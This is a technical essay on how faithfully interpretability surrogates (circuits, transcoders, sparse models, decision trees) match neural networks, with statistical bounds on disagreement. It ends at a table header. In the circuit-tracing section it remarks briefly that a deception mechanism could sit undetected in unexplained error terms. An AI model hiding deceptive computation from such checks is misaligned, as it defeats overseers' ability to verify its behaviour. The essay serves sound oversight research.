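The best-known circuit in a language model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found it in GPT-2 small, which prefers the right name on 99.3% of such prompts, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use this to turn attention away from "John". A third group, the name movers, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

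Wang and colleagues switched off the other heads by replacing each head's activations with averages over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. The averages keep what the sentences share, such as grammar, but not which name appears twice in the original sentence. The circuit then had to pass three tests.

Wang and colleagues first measured faithfulness. The circuit's average logit difference was within 0.46 of the network's, so they credit it with 87% of the network's performance.

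The second was completeness, which requires the circuit C and the network M to stay similar after someone removes the same set of heads K from both:

incompleteness = | F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

In this formula, F is the average logit difference. The test exposes backups, like the second node in the "A or B" network from the first section. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. They added eight of these heads to the circuit, which then did well when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But when they chose the heads in K one at a time to maximize the mismatch, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, which showed that the circuit was still incomplete.

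The third test, minimality, checks that the circuit contains no unnecessary heads. All 26 heads passed because each changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value in at least one setting.

Selecting for faithfulness alone would have produced a worse circuit. A simpler version, without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer, came within 0.1 of the network's logit difference, but removing random sets of heads easily showed that it was incomplete. The task also needs more than the circuit's 26 heads. The tests left every MLP in place, and GPT-2 small can't do the task at all without the MLPs after the first layer.

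Even so, the circuit led to a correct prediction about the network's behavior. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating the other name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the share of prompts on which the network gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When they repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit.

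### The score depends on the ablation

The 87% is partly a result of how Wang and colleagues switched off, or ablated, the other heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways. The score rose when they ablated edges instead of whole heads. It fell when they replaced activations with those from another prompt (resampling) instead of with averages, or when they ablated the excluded heads at every position in the sentence. The version that best represents the original hypothesis, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole network does.

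The score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives a score of 100%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Both methods hide the errors on individual prompts. For the real circuit, Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent.

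The choice of ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling replaces these positions with identical ones, so the edge seems unnecessary, but setting the edge to zero breaks the program. An earlier study had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation, so three automated methods that used resampling seemed to miss part of it. When Miller and colleagues matched the ablations, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

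Ablation can also give the worse of two circuits the better score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits of equal size that four automated methods had found for four language-model tasks. They scored each circuit by its KL divergence from the intact network on one set of prompts, then used other prompts to measure how often it gave the network's answer (or, for one task, the correct answer). The circuit with the better score did worse on the new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

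They also made their own candidates by swapping components in and out of published circuits. The table gives the share of pairs in which the worse candidate got the better score.

| Task | Resampling | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Documenting a Python function | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Completing an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

The comparison favours resampling, because the test on new prompts also used resampling. Some reversals are also expected, since KL divergence changes with confidence even when the answer stays the same. But the errors could be large. When zero ablation misranked two acronym circuits, the one it ranked higher matched the network's answers less often than the other, by an average of 25 percentage points.

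Geng and colleagues trace part of the problem to the inputs that the remaining components receive after ablation, which they would not receive in the intact network. Some circuits may tolerate these inputs better than others. When the researchers restored selected signals from the intact network, 96 of 100 selected wrong preferences reversed. A developer who searches for the highest-scoring circuit may therefore find the one that best tolerates ablation.

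### What the last ten points cost

A circuit's size depends heavily on the score it has to reach. Elimadi trained GPT-2 small further on ordinary text and measured how many edges it needed for the indirect-object task. A second copy received adversarial training, which adds inputs whose internal representations have been shifted to raise the model's loss. Both copies got over 99% of the prompts right.

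| Required score | Edges, ordinary training | Edges, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

These are the first sizes on a coarse grid that reached each score, so a better search might find smaller circuits. Still, for the ordinary model, raising the target from 85% to 95% increased the circuit from 3% of the graph's 32,491 edges to 49%, so cutting the shortfall to a third took about 16 times as many edges. The decision tree that approximated a diagonal line needed only three times as many leaves to cut its error to a third.

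The target also determines which model looks simpler. At 70% the ordinary model has the smaller circuit, but at 95% its circuit is eight times larger than the other model's. A paper that reported only the 85% result would show circuits of equal size. Anyone judging a circuit should therefore ask for the whole curve of circuit size against target. This is especially important for claims about rare failures, which may depend on the thousands of edges that a looser target leaves out.

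A circuit can also look small because of how it is tested. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova et al., 2026) found that a small subgraph, mostly from the early layers, can reconstruct the head of a language model's output distribution (its most likely tokens). A test that checks only the top choice may therefore accept a much smaller circuit than one that compares all the probabilities.

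Adding edges to a circuit can make its score worse on a single input. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, define unfaithfulness as |1 − F|, so zero is best. On a subject-verb agreement task, the unfaithfulness for one prompt rose from 0.267 with a 31-edge circuit to about 80 with a larger one.

This can happen when edges have opposing effects that nearly cancel. Suppose four edges change the logit difference by 0.90, −0.89, 0.80 and −0.80, for a total of 0.01. A circuit with the first two edges matches the network exactly. Adding the third edge raises the circuit's total to 0.81, which is 81 times the network's, so the unfaithfulness rises to 80. Adding the fourth edge returns the unfaithfulness to zero.

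Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores usually come from prompts like this, where the network's own effect is close to zero and dividing by it inflates an ordinary error. They consider the variation largely benign, which is reasonable when comparing circuits on average. But an effect near zero can also mean that the network only slightly favors one answer over another, and in that case, as with the decision trees, a small error may hide a hazard.

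Wu and colleagues also found that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for different sentence templates, even when people would call the task the same. On the verb task, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. In one case, a circuit that promoted plural verbs in one sentence promoted singular verbs when applied to another. A circuit's score on a fixed list of templates may therefore be a poor predictor of its score on a new phrasing, and nobody can list every way to phrase a request.

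### Exact agreement with an unexplained remainder

Whole attention heads and MLPs are hard to interpret because each does many unrelated jobs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic replaced the MLPs with features that people can more easily label. They trained cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. They call the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs a replacement model.

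Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement for their 18-layer research model had 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. This excludes the easiest predictions, so the match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text. The 50% figure applies only to the research model, although they used the same method on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

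To study a particular prompt, they build a second version that matches the model exactly. They run the original model, compare each MLP's output with the transcoder's reconstruction, and add back the difference:

MLP output = reconstruction from features + error term

They also fix the attention patterns and the scaling in layer normalization at their values for that prompt. The resulting model reproduces every activation and output on the prompt, so its disagreement rate there is zero.

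The agreement is guaranteed no matter how bad the transcoder is. If its features reconstructed nothing, the error term would equal the whole MLP output and the match would still be perfect. The exact match therefore provides no evidence that anyone understands the computation. It also doesn't carry over to other prompts, because each prompt needs new error terms, and calculating them requires running the original network. Ameisen and colleagues compare their method to approximating a curve near one point, where the approximation matches the curve at first but diverges from it farther away.

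A more informative measure is how much of the output depends on the error terms. The method draws a graph of how features influence each other and the output. Error terms have no incoming edges, so a reader can see that they matter but can't trace what caused them. In one published example, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt, and the other 39% began at error terms. A mechanism for deception could be entirely within that 39% without making the explanation disagree with the network.

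The fixed attention patterns hide something too. The graph shows what information moved between words, but not why the model moved it.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested their graphs by changing features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. They also perturbed the exact-match version and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are a good source of hypotheses, and Ameisen and colleagues mainly use them that way.

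An example from Ameisen and colleagues shows how a readable graph may misdescribe the mechanism. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed these into features at the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues also saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other across layers, which the cross-layer graph can't show. If the original model relies on this reinforcement, the cross-layer graph is wrong about how the model works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a similar error in a toy model.

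### Networks trained to be sparse

A developer can avoid replacement parts by training a network with few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then pruned the model to the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, setting the parts they removed to their average values. A loss of 0.15 corresponds to giving the right completion a probability of about 86%.

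The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a similarly capable dense model (one with almost no zero weights). One circuit, which determines whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects the opening mark, and another indicates which kind it is. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. Keeping only the circuit preserved performance on the task, and removing it from the full model severely damaged performance.

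Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list should dilute the average. The full model did close long nested lists with too few brackets, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than a high score on the original prompts, because the explanation predicted a failure that was not used in the pruning.

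The 0.15 target, though, measures how well the circuit gets the right answer, not how closely it matches the model. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that ablating to averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates their main results and presents evidence that the circuits do not reflect the model's "true computations". Wu and colleagues found that these models still use different circuits for different templates.

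Sparse training seems to make the individual parts easier to read. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in dense models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable systems. In work they describe as preliminary, they also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark feature in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to output the other quotation mark.

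### Splitting the weights into pieces

Parameter decomposition works on an existing dense network and divides up its weights rather than its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces and a leftover:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece responds to one direction, V, in the incoming activations and writes to one direction, U, in the output. A second network learns to predict which pieces matter for each token. Training requires the output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the remaining pieces is partly or wholly removed. Only removing them all at once would be a weaker test, because two pieces with opposite effects could cancel out and both seem unimportant.

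Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active pieces. On average, about 205 of them matter for a given token. The table shows the model's loss on new text when the leftover is removed. The last column gives the share of its total training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| What remains | Loss | Equivalent point in training |
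|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, others randomly reduced | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A loss of 2.72, which looks almost perfect, shows only that the pieces add up to nearly the original weights. The claim that about 205 pieces explain a prediction depends on the fourth row, where the model uses only those pieces and predicts text about as well as it did after 12% of its training.

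The leftover doesn't contribute to these scores, unlike the error terms in circuit tracing, so it can't improve them. Bushnaq and colleagues still regard a good reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for having found the network's mechanisms. The results also get much worse when an optimiser chooses which supposedly unimportant pieces to reduce. The KL divergence from the original model rises from 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps to 40.2 after 320.

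A full decomposition takes a lot of computation, so *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes only what a model needs for chosen inputs and puts everything else into a catch-all component. For the same four-layer model, it extracted 1,638 pieces that process CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. With the catch-all switched off, the pieces had a KL divergence from the original model of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested. On English, they mostly predicted "the". With the catch-all switched on, the model would match the original on English too, but the decomposition would not explain how it processes English.

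Vigouroux and Sharkey also tested whether they could use the pieces to change a model predictably. Python programmers usually abbreviate the libraries numpy and pandas as "np" and "pd". In a 12-layer model, the researchers found two pairs of pieces specific to these abbreviations and swapped their output directions. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. They had not optimised the decomposition for such swaps, so the swaps' success provides evidence about the model's mechanism that matching its outputs could not.

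## Bounding the rate of disagreement from tests

Every fidelity figure so far comes from a limited number of inputs, but a claim about a network usually covers many more. Tests can limit how often the surrogate and the network disagree on the rest, as long as the test inputs are independent draws from the distribution that the claim covers. (The next section deals with inputs from outside that distribution.)

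### No disagreements in n tests

Suppose a surrogate disagrees with the network on a share p of inputs. One random test shows agreement with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all show agreement with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. A surrogate that disagrees on 1% of inputs would get through 300 tests without a disagreement only about once in 20 attempts, and a worse one would do so less often. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that brings the probability down to 5%:

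p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. For 99% confidence the limit is 4.6/n, because the natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6.

The 95% means that, whatever the true rate of disagreement, the method gives a limit that is too low in at most 5% of test runs. The probability that a particular surrogate is within its limit can differ from 95%, because it also depends on how likely a close match was before the tests.

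The programs that Goworek and colleagues obtained from a Breakout-playing network chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states they tested. If those states were independent draws, the upper limit on the rate of disagreement would be 3/49,189, or about 6 in 100,000. At that rate, the programs could still disagree with the network about 600 times in ten million decisions.

But game states are not independent draws, because each one follows from the last. *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026) compares programs that play another game, and notes that the game's engine is deterministic once the starting world is fixed. Two programs that agree at every decision therefore pass through the same states. In such a game, the starting conditions determine the whole sequence, so a complete game is one independent test, however many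 decisions it contains.

Goworek and colleagues also report that their programs and the network had the same average score, 502.9, over 1,000 games. If a program and the network played all 1,000 games identically, we can be 95% confident that they disagree in at most 0.3% of games. In the worst case, the program disagrees with the network at every decision in those games, so if games are about equally long, the limit per decision is also 0.3%, or 30,000 disagreements in ten million decisions instead of 600. The real number is probably far lower, but we can't prove that from these tests.

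Tests of language models have the same problem when they use templates. GPT-2 small uses different circuits for different sentence templates, so a surrogate may match it on every prompt from one template and fail on every prompt from another. In that case, 50,000 prompts made from 20 templates are closer to 20 independent tests than to 50,000.

### When a few tests disagree

Most surrogates disagree with the network at least once. The exact upper limit after k disagreements in n tests is the value of p at which k or fewer disagreements would have a probability of 5%:

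Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. When k is 0, the left side is (1 − p)ⁿ again. The table gives the limit for 1,000 tests and the number of tests needed to lower the limit to one in 1,000.

| Disagreements | Upper limit after 1,000 tests | Tests needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.47% | about 4,700 |
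| 2 | 0.63% | about 6,300 |
| 5 | 1.05% | about 10,500 |
| 10 | 1.69% | about 17,000 |

A tester has to choose the number of tests in advance. Suppose someone plans 3,000 tests, finds one disagreement and extends the run to 4,700, because one disagreement is acceptable at that size. A surrogate whose true disagreement rate is 0.1% would pass at 3,000 tests 5% of the time and at 4,700 another 2.6%, so the confidence is about 92% instead of 95%.

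### From the surrogate's failures to the network's

Someone who offers a surrogate as evidence of safety wants to get from the surrogate's failure rate to the network's. Suppose the network fails on some input. If the surrogate gives the same output, it fails too, and if it gives a different output, the two disagree. Every failure of the network is therefore either a failure of the surrogate or a disagreement, so

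Pr[f fails] ≤ Pr[g fails] + Pr[f ≠ g]

The earlier inequality for harmful answers counted only missed hazards. This gives a lower limit, but a person must judge which disagreements are missed hazards, whereas a computer can count disagreements.

The limit can be far above the network's true error rate. In the chatbot example, the rule "refuse if the request names a weapon" gives the wrong output on 15% of ordinary requests and disagrees with the chatbot on 10%. The limit on the chatbot's error rate is therefore 25%, but the chatbot is wrong on 5% of these requests.

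The inequality also requires that the outputs we compare include everything that determines whether an output is a failure. A surrogate that predicts only "answer" or "refuse" fails this condition if the harm depends on the content of the answer. The network could give one person a harmless summary and another a working recipe, and both would count as agreement with a surrogate that predicted "answer".

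Now suppose that a surrogate fails on one input in a million, and that tests have limited its disagreement with the network to one in 1,000. The limit on the network's failure rate is

0.000001 + 0.001 = 0.001001

or about one in 1,000, almost the same as for the earlier surrogate with 99.9% fidelity that predicted no harmful outputs. Making the surrogate safer therefore hardly helps.

To support a claim that the network fails at most once in a million inputs, the tests would have to show that the surrogate and the network disagree less than once in a million. That takes at least 3 million tests without a disagreement, and each test requires running the network. If the tester can recognise a failure, 3 million network outputs without one support the same claim directly, so the surrogate is unnecessary.

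Direct testing also gives a lower limit on the failure rate when disagreements are harmless. Suppose the network disagrees with its surrogate ten times in 3 million tests, but none of the network's outputs is a failure. Direct testing gives a limit of one failure in a million. Using the surrogate gives a limit of at least 5.7 in a million, because all ten disagreements count towards it.

A surrogate is useful when comparing two outputs takes much less time than judging one. Suppose a network recommends drug doses, and a pharmacist needs five minutes to decide whether a dose is safe. Judging 3 million doses would take 250,000 hours. If the surrogate is a table with 200 entries, the pharmacist can check all of it in 17 hours, and a computer can then compare the network with the table on 3 million patient records. If every entry is safe and the network always agrees with the table, the network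 gives an unsafe dose to at most about one in a million patients like those in the records.

A surrogate can also help when something other than sampling bounds the disagreement. For example, the algorithm for born-again tree ensembles constructs a tree that matches the original ensemble on every input. The disagreement term is then zero, so whatever we prove about the tree's predictions also holds for the ensemble's.

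### What the method achieves in practice

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, use this inequality to limit the error rates of image classifiers. Deciding whether a classifier is right requires a correct label, but comparing two classifiers requires only images. Their theorem for the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, combines the inequality with the exact binomial limit. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m unlabelled images,

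error(f) ≤ error(g) + B(k, m, δ)

Here k is the number of images on which f and g disagree, and B is the upper limit from the previous formula with δ in place of 0.05. The surrogate's own error rate is also unknown, so it needs a second limit. The chance that at least one limit is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, so two 95% limits give a combined confidence of at least 90%.

They tried several kinds of surrogate on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The best was a network of the same design as the original, trained on a random part of the training data. Another was a network trained on part of the data, with a small, heavily compressed adjustment added. All the limits hold with 99% confidence.

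| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network's error on test images | 0.50% | 5.84% |
| Limit using the best surrogate | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Compressed surrogate: limit on its own error | 2.45% | 20.15% |
| Compressed surrogate: limit on the original's error | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Limit from an earlier method without a surrogate | 86.55% | 90.58% |

The earlier method's limits are almost useless, since random guessing among ten classes gives an error of 90%. The surrogates give much tighter limits, but testing directly on labelled images gives tighter ones still. Each data set has 10,000 labelled test images, so applying the binomial formula to the error rates in the first row gives 99% limits of about 0.7% and 6.4%. The surrogate method is meant for cases where there are too few labels for such a test.

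For the compressed surrogate, disagreement adds about 1 percentage point to the limit for MNIST and 15 to the limit for CIFAR-10. None of these surrogates is readable. The compressed adjustment takes up about 0.04 kilobytes, not counting the network it adjusts. Bazinet and colleagues report that disagreement is very small when the surrogate has the same architecture as the original, and say that finding a surrogate for a very complex model can be difficult. A decision tree or short program for CIFAR-10 would probably disagree with the network much more often.

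They also measured how the limit depends on the number of unlabelled images. With fewer than 1,000 images it varied widely, and beyond 1,000 to 2,000 it hardly improved. We should expect this when the disagreement rate is around 1%. Ten disagreements in 1,000 tests give a 95% limit of 1.69%, and 108 in 10,800 give 1.17%, so nearly eleven times as many tests lower the limit by only half a percentage point. Larger samples help more when failures are rare. If there are no disagreements, ten times as many tests cut the limit to a tenth, and those extra tests are necessary to support a claim about one input in a million.

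The same method can check whether a modified network still behaves like the original. Developers often quantize a network, or store its weights with fewer bits, to make it run faster. Bazinet and colleagues did this to two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, that classify product reviews as positive or negative. With 4 bits per weight, they could bound the rate of disagreement with the original at about 2%. The quantized model's error rate is then at most about 2 percentage points higher, which may be acceptable for reviews. But if the original were known to fail on only one in a million inputs, we could conclude from this bound only that the quantized version fails on at most about one in 50.

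### Choosing a surrogate on the test set

The binomial limit holds only if the builder chooses a surrogate before looking at the test results. Suppose a builder tries 1,000 surrogates on the same 300 inputs and keeps one that has no disagreements. The rule gives a limit of 1%. But if all 1,000 actually disagree with the network on 2% of inputs, each has a 0.23% chance of showing no disagreements in 300 tests. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one shows none is 90%, so the builder would report a false limit 90% of the time instead of 5%.

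One remedy is to share the 5% among the N candidates, so that the chance of any limit being wrong is still at most 5%. If the chosen surrogate has no disagreements, its limit becomes

ln(N / 0.05) / n

With 1,000 candidates the limit is 9.9/n, so 300 tests give 3.3%. The limit grows slowly with the number of candidates, but a builder who might have picked any of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible 1,000-bit descriptions gets a limit of 696/n, which is 232 times as high as for a surrogate chosen beforehand. A surrogate with a short description needs less data for this kind of guarantee, so simplicity has a benefit separate from readability.

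Bazinet and colleagues ran into this drawback when they used the same reviews to train surrogates for the two language models and to count disagreements. They measured error on a scale from 0 to 0.18. For DistilBERT, the test error was 0.012 and the limit was 0.059. For GPT-2, the test error was 0.010 and the limit was 0.152, not far below the maximum. Their best results on images came from the surrogate trained on a random part of the data, because the rest could serve as a fresh test set and the limit didn't have to allow for a choice.

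### Decision trees with a guarantee

Ozaki and colleagues apply the same reasoning to every tree that an algorithm could have returned. They give a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ (probably), the returned tree disagrees with the network on at most a fraction ε of inputs (approximately correct).

The derivation takes three steps. A tree with a disagreement rate above ε matches the network on all m training examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). If there are N possible trees, the chance that any bad one matches every example is at most N · e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives the number of examples that are enough:

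m = ln(N / δ) / ε

Trees rarely match every training example, so Ozaki and colleagues extend the result to trees that make up to k mistakes. With k mistakes allowed, it is enough to have

m ≥ (1/ε) · [ ln( N · (k + 1) · ε¹⁻ᵏ / δ ) + k ] + k

Ozaki and colleagues tested this on four language models, two versions each of BERT and the related RoBERTa. Each model filled in the first word of sentences such as "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer", and the tree had to predict whether that word would be "he" or "she". The sentences combine 5 periods of birth, 9 places and 8 occupations, which are encoded for the tree as 22 yes-or-no features. They set ε to 20% and δ to 10%, aiming for 90% confidence that fidelity was at least 80%.

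They estimate that there are 3²², or about 31 billion, trees with three tests. The first formula then requires 133 examples. Their own formula gives 124 when no mistakes are allowed (k = 0), because one step in the proof doesn't hold in that case. The requirement rises to 546 examples for larger trees and more mistakes.

Only 360 different sentences exist, so Ozaki and colleagues could run the model on all of them and find the exact disagreement rate as a check. The table shows averages over ten runs for trees with ten tests, fitted on 409 random draws with up to ten mistakes allowed.

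| Model | Disagreement on training examples | Disagreement on all 360 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| BERT-base | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| BERT-large | 0.2% | 0.9% |

The true rates of disagreement are far below the guaranteed 20%, but about two to four times the rates on the training examples. Reporting the training figures as fidelity would have made every tree look better than it is. Even the worst of these trees is good enough for the study's purpose, which was to look for gender bias. Occupation mattered most to the models' choices, and the most common rule in the trees was that nurses are "she".

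The guarantee assumes that some tree in the class matches the network on every input, which is unlikely for a language model if the trees are small. This assumption ensures that a tree with few enough mistakes exists. If the algorithm finds such a tree without it, the derivation above still holds, because it applies to every tree in the class whatever the network does. But the algorithm may find none, and then the theorem guarantees nothing. This happened in the experiment, where trees needed 18 tests to match every training example for all four models, and at least 10 to make no more than five mistakes.

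A fresh test set avoids the assumption that something in the surrogate's class could match the network. Once the tree is fixed, the tree and the network either agree or disagree on each new input, so the binomial limit on the rate of disagreement applies however many disagreements the test finds. The same holds if the surrogate is a program or another network instead of a tree.

A fresh test set also needs fewer examples. The builder can show with 90% confidence that one fixed tree disagrees on at most 20% of sentences by drawing 11 new sentences and finding no disagreements, or 18 and finding one. If the builder drew another 409 sentences and the tree disagreed on 23 of them, about the rate for RoBERTa-base, the upper limit on the disagreement rate would be roughly 7% instead of 20%.

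A builder who finds a disagreement and repairs the surrogate has fitted it to the test inputs, and needs new inputs to set the next limit on the rate of disagreement. To claim a rate of at most one in a million, the builder needs another 3 million independent draws after every repair.

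## Searching for inputs on which the explanation fails

The limits in the previous section hold only for the distribution that supplied the test inputs. In use, the network may receive other inputs, or the same inputs in other proportions. Let P be the test distribution and Q the distribution in use, and suppose no input is more than w times as common under Q as under P. Then

disagreement(g, f; Q) ≤ w × disagreement(g, f; P)

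In the chatbot example, requests about poison make up 2% of ordinary traffic and 20% of the traffic from people seeking harmful help, so w is 10. The disagreement rate on ordinary traffic is 10%, so the limit on the rate among people seeking harmful help is 100%, although the true rate is 30%. Similarly, 3,000 tests on inputs from P without a disagreement limit the rate on P to 0.1%, but if w is 1,000, the limit on Q is again 100%. If Q produces inputs that P never does, no number of tests from P gives a limit for Q. A tester therefore has to search for disagreements deliberately as well as sample at random.

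### Brackets nested deeper than in training

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The first layer computes how deeply nested each position is, and the second uses that depth to attend to the bracket that needs closing.

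An attention head decides where to look by comparing a list of numbers from the current position, the query, with a list from each earlier position, the key. In these networks each list has 32 numbers. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways, each of which gives a surrogate for the network:

- **Singular value decomposition (SVD)** finds the directions that account for most of the keys and queries, and the surrogate keeps only the first few.
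- **Clustering** replaces each key or query with the centre of the nearest group of similar ones.
- **One-hot attention** puts all the attention on the best-matching position, where the network spreads some of it over others.

They fitted the first two surrogates on 1,000 training sequences, while one-hot attention needs no data. They then compared the surrogates with the network on strings designed to differ from the training data. Some strings kept a familiar pattern of opening and closing brackets but changed the bracket types, some had new patterns, and some had deeper nesting.

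| Test strings | Network's accuracy | SVD with 4 dimensions | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns | 100% | Nearly 100% the same predictions | Close match |
| New patterns | Almost 100% | Clear gap | Close match |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% | Clear gap | Gap, with the surrogate slightly more accurate |

The four-dimensional surrogate seemed to explain the head when tested only on familiar patterns, but its dimensions mostly capture coarse facts about a position, such as whether its depth is odd or even. On new patterns, the simplified heads tended to attend to a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one, so they got the parity right but the exact depth wrong. Even an eight-dimensional surrogate did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the network did well.

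The one-hot surrogate fails in the other direction. At greater depths, the network sometimes attends most to the correct bracket but gives too much attention to others, and makes a mistake. The surrogate ignores the others and gets the answer right. Someone relying on the SVD surrogate would therefore be too pessimistic about how the network handles deep nesting, while someone relying on the one-hot surrogate would be too optimistic.

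Friedman and colleagues repeated the SVD test on larger transformers trained to predict the next character of computer code. The training data were Java functions with up to three levels of brackets, and each surrogate was made by simplifying one attention head. On characters that the original network predicted correctly, the surrogates matched it less often in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the same function. Simplifying one head to 16 of its 64 dimensions cut agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. This head seems to find the earlier occurrence of a word and copy what came next.

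Deeper nesting produced a visible gap with the artificial brackets but not in Java. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in code written by people, other clues help to predict which bracket comes next. It would have been hard to guess in advance that a new programming language would matter and deeper nesting would not. These networks are small, and simplifying a whole circuit instead of one head might produce larger gaps.

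### The average and the worst case

Even within the original task, a surrogate can match the network well on average but badly on particular inputs. To find such inputs, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured how far three published circuits diverge from their networks in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. One is the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Another completes lists of parameters in the documentation of Python functions. The third, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences like "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a number above 94.

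Their measure is the KL divergence. If f(t) and g(t) are the probabilities that the network and the surrogate give to token t, it is

D(f ‖ g) = Σ f(t) · ln( f(t) / g(t) )

where the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose the network gives one name a probability of 90% and another 10%, while the circuit gives each 50%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. It becomes large when the circuit gives almost no probability to a token that the network expects. If the network were certain of a token, a divergence of 14.64 would mean that the circuit gave that token one chance in 2.3 million.

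The activations outside the circuit came from a second, corrupted prompt. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew 1,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 corrupted ones and tested every combination, a million pairs for each circuit. They also tested a million matched pairs for each circuit, in which the two prompts shared details such as the place and the object, as the prompts did when researchers first found the circuits.

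| Circuit | Pairs | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
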